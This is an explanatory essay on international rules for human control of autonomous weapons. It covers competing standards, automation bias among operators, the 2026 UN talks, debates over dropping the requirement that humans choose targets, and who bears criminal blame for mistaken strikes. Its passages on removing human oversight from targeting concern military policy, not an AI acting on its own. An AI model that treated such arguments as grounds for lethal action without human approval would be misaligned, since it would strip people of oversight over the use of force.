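Official definitions of an autonomous weapon don't cover how well people supervise it, so a duty to supervise properly has to come from other rules. Governments and campaigners have argued for more than a decade over what those rules should require. Much of the argument concerns three similar-sounding phrases that set different standards, and an officer who approves each target in 20 seconds would probably fail to meet one of them but could meet the other two.

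### Three standards of control

Humanitarian organisations and campaigners favour "meaningful human control". The ICRC used the phrase in the title of *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the week of the UN conference in November. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants to prohibit weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). No treaty defines the phrase, but its supporters generally mean that a person must have enough information, time, ability and authority to decide on a use of force.

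The United States prefers the term "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Pentagon treats as flexible. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. But nobody has to approve each target, because a commander can exercise the required judgment before launch.

The UN Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) combined the two ideas in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under its December 2025 draft, this means in part that states should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. A human should also assess the legal obligations, and the weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly, including through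 learning during use, without human intervention.

| | Meaningful human control | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Context-appropriate human judgement and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main backers | ICRC, Human Rights Watch, Stop Killer Robots | United States | UN expert group, by provisional consensus |
| Time | Enough to decide on the use of force | No minimum, and the judgment can come before launch | No minimum |
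| Knowledge | Enough about the target and its surroundings | Training, and an interface the operator understands | The weapon's capabilities, limits and likely effects |
| Power to refuse | Authority and ability to refuse an attack | Procedures for deactivating functions | Timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct or similar mechanism |

The "and/or" is a large concession, because a drone that destroys itself after 30 minutes would meet that clause even if nobody could call it back before then.

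Unlike the other standards, the UN draft's limits on area, duration and number of attacks do not depend on anyone's vigilance. If a drone can make only three attacks before someone has to renew its permission, an inattentive supervisor can let through at most three mistakes, though the limits do not help the supervisor notice the first one.

Governments can also accept the same phrase and mean different things by it. Before the expert group adopted its final report, Turkey's delegate said that references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript.

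### Where the rules name automation bias

Two international texts address automation bias as well as human control in general. One is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), a non-binding text that the United States launched and more than 50 governments have endorsed. It calls on states to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits, make judgments that fit the context and reduce the risk of automation bias.

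The Declaration covers military AI in general, so its training provision applies to an officer who approves a target list as well as to one who supervises a drone. But training is a modest remedy. It reduced automation bias among the students Skitka studied but did not eliminate it.

The UN draft of December 2025 goes beyond training and says that states should take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", before a weapon's deployment and throughout its life. An earlier version used the words "detect, correct or mitigate" in relation to bias, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. To detect the bias, an army would have to find out how often its own operators follow wrong advice, but it can claim to have prevented the bias without ever measuring it.

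The draft's clause on testing could fill this gap. It calls for realistic simulations of a weapon's use in its intended operating conditions. These would measure automation bias if they included ordinary operators and some wrong targets.

### The UN talks in 2026

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply.

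Russia, the United States and some other states had insisted on changes. The final version no longer refers to design and development, to ethical considerations, or to a weapon's predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Some of these cuts affect operators directly, because operators cannot match their trust to a weapon's reliability without knowing it, and designers decide whether contrary evidence is on the screen or hidden in menus. Human Rights Watch does not list the sentence on automation bias among the cuts, so it may have survived.

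The report may also apply to some targeting software. It describes an autonomous weapon as weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. Sari argues in EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the looser wording could cover sensors and analytical software that only feed data to a network containing an autonomous weapon. Such software might then need a legal review as part of a weapon. The group's chair said the new wording meant the same as the old, so this question will probably come up again.

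Support for negotiations grew quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 parties to the convention, about 55% of its members. In October, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

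The convention works by consensus, so one objector can block a decision. Before the Review Conference of 16–20 November, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

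The two-year compromise of 21 November leaves the expert group to recommend whether the instrument should be binding. News reports disagree about whether states agreed to negotiate. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026) describes an agreement to open formal negotiations, while Khaama Press writes that countries failed to agree on launching them. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, took a position between the two, saying that states had a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The compromise puts no new duty on any operator or commander before 2028.

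Opponents of a treaty argue that existing law is enough. According to ThePrint, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert group, told Reuters that other states want new rules to close supposed gaps in accountability, because the law of war places obligations on states and individuals, not machines. The opponents are right that an attack on civilians is already illegal, whatever selects the target. But existing law does not specify how long a person must have to check a target or what the display must show, and they have not offered to settle those questions in another binding form.

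### Pressure to give machines the choice

Some defence ministries were considering reducing human control over weapons while diplomats negotiated over it. In June 2026, British officials were considering ending the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing a Financial Times report. One official said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries were having similar debates. In Ukraine, drones increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts their link to the operator.

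The British official's argument is much stronger for some weapons than for others. An interceptor that waits for approval may miss an incoming drone, and a drone with a jammed link cannot receive approval. British warships already carry the automatic Phalanx gun, so the requirement has never been absolute in practice. But these cases don't justify letting software choose which building to bomb, because a building won't move while someone checks the target carefully. A government could relax the rule for air defence and jammed links and keep it for everything else, but the published account does not show whether British officials are considering such a narrow change.

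The United States had no such requirement to remove, and the Pentagon's directive is due for revision. Semafor describes a push there for fully autonomous AI-guided weapons, and quotes a senior special operations officer who said troops must be "careful" that AI delivers violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". American officials have long argued that autonomy can also protect civilians. In a 2018 working paper, the United States told the UN group that autonomy could make attacks more accurate and give commanders a better picture of where civilians are. That is plausible for a weapon that can recognise an ambulance and break off its attack, though the benefit depends on how well the weapon performs against an enemy trying to deceive it.

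The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon raised the question of who should set limits on the military use of AI. In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow the military to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The company insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human oversight. The Pentagon replied that the law and its own policies should govern military operations, and that a supplier should have no veto over them. When Anthropic refused, Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court.

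Each side had a reasonable case. Anthropic is unelected, and a commander cannot plan around software whose maker may object during a war. But the company knows more than most of its customers about how its models fail. The phrase "any lawful purpose" also does not rule out autonomous weapons, because American law and policy do not forbid them. The contract would have been one of the few binding limits on that use.

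Anthropic's exception would not have affected the uses of Claude that matter most for automation bias, such as ranking targets inside Maven. A rule against fully autonomous weapons permits such ranking as long as people approve the strikes, even if they do so in a hurry.

### A ban on weapons that target people

Some proposed rules focus on the target instead of the supervisor. In its working paper for the expert group, the ICRC (2026) recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military "by nature". A tank is military by nature, whereas a school becomes a military objective only through its use, for example if soldiers move in. Judging how people are using a building takes much more knowledge of the situation than recognising a tank.

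Stop Killer Robots also argues that developers can reduce the social biases in a system but never eliminate them, so automated killing would disproportionately harm groups that already suffer discrimination. It regards automation bias as another threat to meaningful human control. According to Anews, the UN human rights office warned that criminal organisations and armed groups could get hold of autonomous weapons if they are not banned. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, urges governments to act before armed forces come to depend on these weapons.

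A defender of these weapons can answer that soldiers are lawful targets. A ban would forbid a machine from stopping infantry as they storm an outpost, yet allow it to destroy a lorry with 20 soldiers inside. This is a fair objection to the idea that a ban would spare combatants. It weakens the case for protecting civilians less, because a machine can recognise a tank far more reliably than it can tell a fighter from a farmer or notice that a wounded soldier has stopped fighting.

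However, the ban would have a large gap, since it would probably not have applied to Lavender, which listed individual people but was not a weapon.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

The UN draft of December 2025 states that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. But to convict a person of most war crimes, a criminal court must also find that they had a particular state of mind. *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a drone that misidentifies a civilian car as a military vehicle and requests its operator's permission to fire.

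To convict someone of intentionally attacking civilians at the International Criminal Court (ICC), a prosecutor has to prove intent and knowledge. An operator who believed the drone's label did not know that the people in the car were civilians. This mistake of fact defeats the charge if the belief was honest, even if it was unreasonable. If the claimed belief is wildly unreasonable, however, judges may conclude that the operator is lying about it. McFarland has proposed treating "wilful blindness" as knowledge, which would cover an operator who strongly suspected the truth and avoided confirming it. No ICC judgment has adopted this, and Coco notes that the operator could still lack the intent to attack civilians.

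Recklessness is a lower standard that covers someone who is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted people of attacking civilians on this basis. Under this standard, an operator could be guilty if they fired despite thinking the label might be wrong, but not if they had no doubt.

Negligence covers people who fail to notice a risk that a reasonable person would notice. The Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal law, requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care. Automation bias is no excuse under this standard and may be the evidence of guilt. But the International Criminal Court cannot convict someone of attacking civilians on the basis of negligence alone, so a state that wanted to punish negligent attacks would have to make them a crime under its own law.

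A mistaken strike therefore rarely leads to a conviction for a war crime. In 2015 an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. US Central Command concluded that it was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital, and it disciplined 16 people administratively. The strike on the school in Minab could raise the same question of intent. If officers believed an outdated record, the UN mission's view that there are grounds to call the strike a war crime is easier to defend under a standard that includes recklessness. The ICC is also unlikely to decide the case, since neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court.

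### Weak and strong bias in one case

Coco treats automation bias and complacency together as forms of overtrust. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish two forms of automation bias by how the operator handles contrary evidence. In the weak form, which they associate with negligence, the operator follows the machine without looking at readily available evidence. In the strong form, the operator is aware of the evidence and follows the machine anyway. They see this as a surrender of judgment, in which the operator treats the machine as a higher authority and fails in the duty to decide.

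Coco's drone example can serve as a test with a few added details. Suppose the drone labels a car an enemy supply vehicle and requests an officer's permission to attack. The officer has two minutes and orders to check recent footage. A 30-second clip, one click away, shows the driver loading crates of fruit at a market. The officer approves the attack, which kills the driver, a trader.

It is weak bias if the officer never opened the clip because the software had been right all week, and strong bias if the officer watched it, saw the fruit and decided the software must have information that people do not.

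| Standard | Officer who never opened the clip | Officer who saw the fruit and deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and knowledge | Not guilty, since they did not know | Not guilty if they honestly believed the label, though judges may not accept that they did |
| Recklessness | Not guilty, unless they suspected that the label was wrong | Guilty if they thought the driver might be a civilian |
| Negligence | Guilty if a reasonable officer would have looked | Guilty if a reasonable officer would have refused or asked for more information |

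The distinction helps, because the second officer is much closer to recklessness, but it does not match the legal test exactly. Jovchevski and colleagues ask whether the officer was aware of the evidence, while recklessness in law depends on whether the officer was aware of the risk. An officer can see crates of fruit and still feel no doubt. The more completely the officer deferred to the machine, the better the defence, which is an uncomfortable result if complete deference is also the worse moral failure.

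The two forms can also be difficult to tell apart. The software's log would show that the officer opened the clip, but not whether they took it in. If they did not, their weak bias would look like strong bias in the log. Experiments have the same problem. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a flight simulation by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine. Three-quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. The instruments contradicted the advice, but the percentages do not show how many pilots noticed the contradiction.

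If the officer had been given eight seconds instead of two minutes, the clip would still have been one click away, but nobody could have watched it in time. Jovchevski and colleagues would not call that case automation bias of either kind. They likewise write that if officers using Lavender had no reasonable chance to verify the targets, the deaths resulted from wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system.

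### When blame should move to others

A fair way to assign blame is to ask what the officer needed to catch the mistake and who could have provided it. The officer with two minutes and a clip had enough to catch it, but eight seconds was too little, and whoever set that pace did more to cause the driver's death than the officer who pressed the button.

Criminal law makes this hard to act on. Commanders can be responsible for crimes by their subordinates that they failed to prevent, but on the orthodox view a subordinate must have committed a crime. If automation bias led the officer to a mistaken belief, and the officer therefore lacked the necessary intent, the officer committed no crime and the commander cannot be responsible for failing to prevent one. Buchan and Tsagourias have proposed that a forbidden act should be enough, even if no subordinate is culpable. Coco reports that court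 practice has not supported this so far.

Another way to assess a commander's responsibility is to consider what the commander knew personally. Suppose software is wrong about one target in ten, the rate that Lavender's users reportedly accepted. An officer who approves one target takes a 10% risk of a mistake, but a commander who orders the approval of 50 targets without further checks can be more than 99% sure that at least one is wrong, if the errors are independent.

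Knowing the error rate cannot be enough for guilt by itself, since every commander in a long war knows that some strikes will hit the wrong people. A decision to drop a feasible check could separate a culpable commander from an unlucky one. The law of war already requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. Knowing the error rate becomes much more damning if a commander had 100 trained officers available but assigned only three, or waived the review of imagery to increase the number of strikes. No court seems to have tested this argument in a case about targeting software.

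Designers are further from the strike. Someone who deliberately programs a weapon to attack protected people could commit a crime, but arranging a display badly is not comparable. The more designers knew about a flaw, the more responsible they are for it. If tests showed that operators missed nine in ten wrong labels because they could not find the clip, and the manufacturer told nobody, it would bear more of the blame than an operator who used the display as the manual instructed. If the manufacturer reported the result and the army bought the system anyway, most of that blame would pass to the army. American civil law partly follows this reasoning, since it tends to protect a military contractor that built what the government approved and warned the government of known dangers.

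Coco suggests that lawmakers consider a crime of negligence, or even liability without fault, for strikes with automated and autonomous weapons, with lower sentences than for intentional crimes. This would close the responsibility gap that automation bias creates, and it might encourage care, although making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their automation bias. However, it could punish whoever is easiest to find. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people with little control over an automated system can take the blame for its failures. An offence that applied only to operators would make this more likely, and extending it to commanders who set an impossible workload would reduce the risk.

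The state can be responsible, and can owe compensation to the driver's family, even if no individual is guilty. Holding the state responsible does not require proving what the officer was thinking, but it also does not show which part of the process failed.

Coco also suggests requiring operators to explain in full why they approved a machine's target or decided not to stop the machine. The officer with two minutes would have to write that they had not opened the clip, or that they had seen the fruit and approved the strike anyway. The officer with eight seconds would not have time to write anything before the next request arrived, and the blank forms would be evidence against whoever set that pace.
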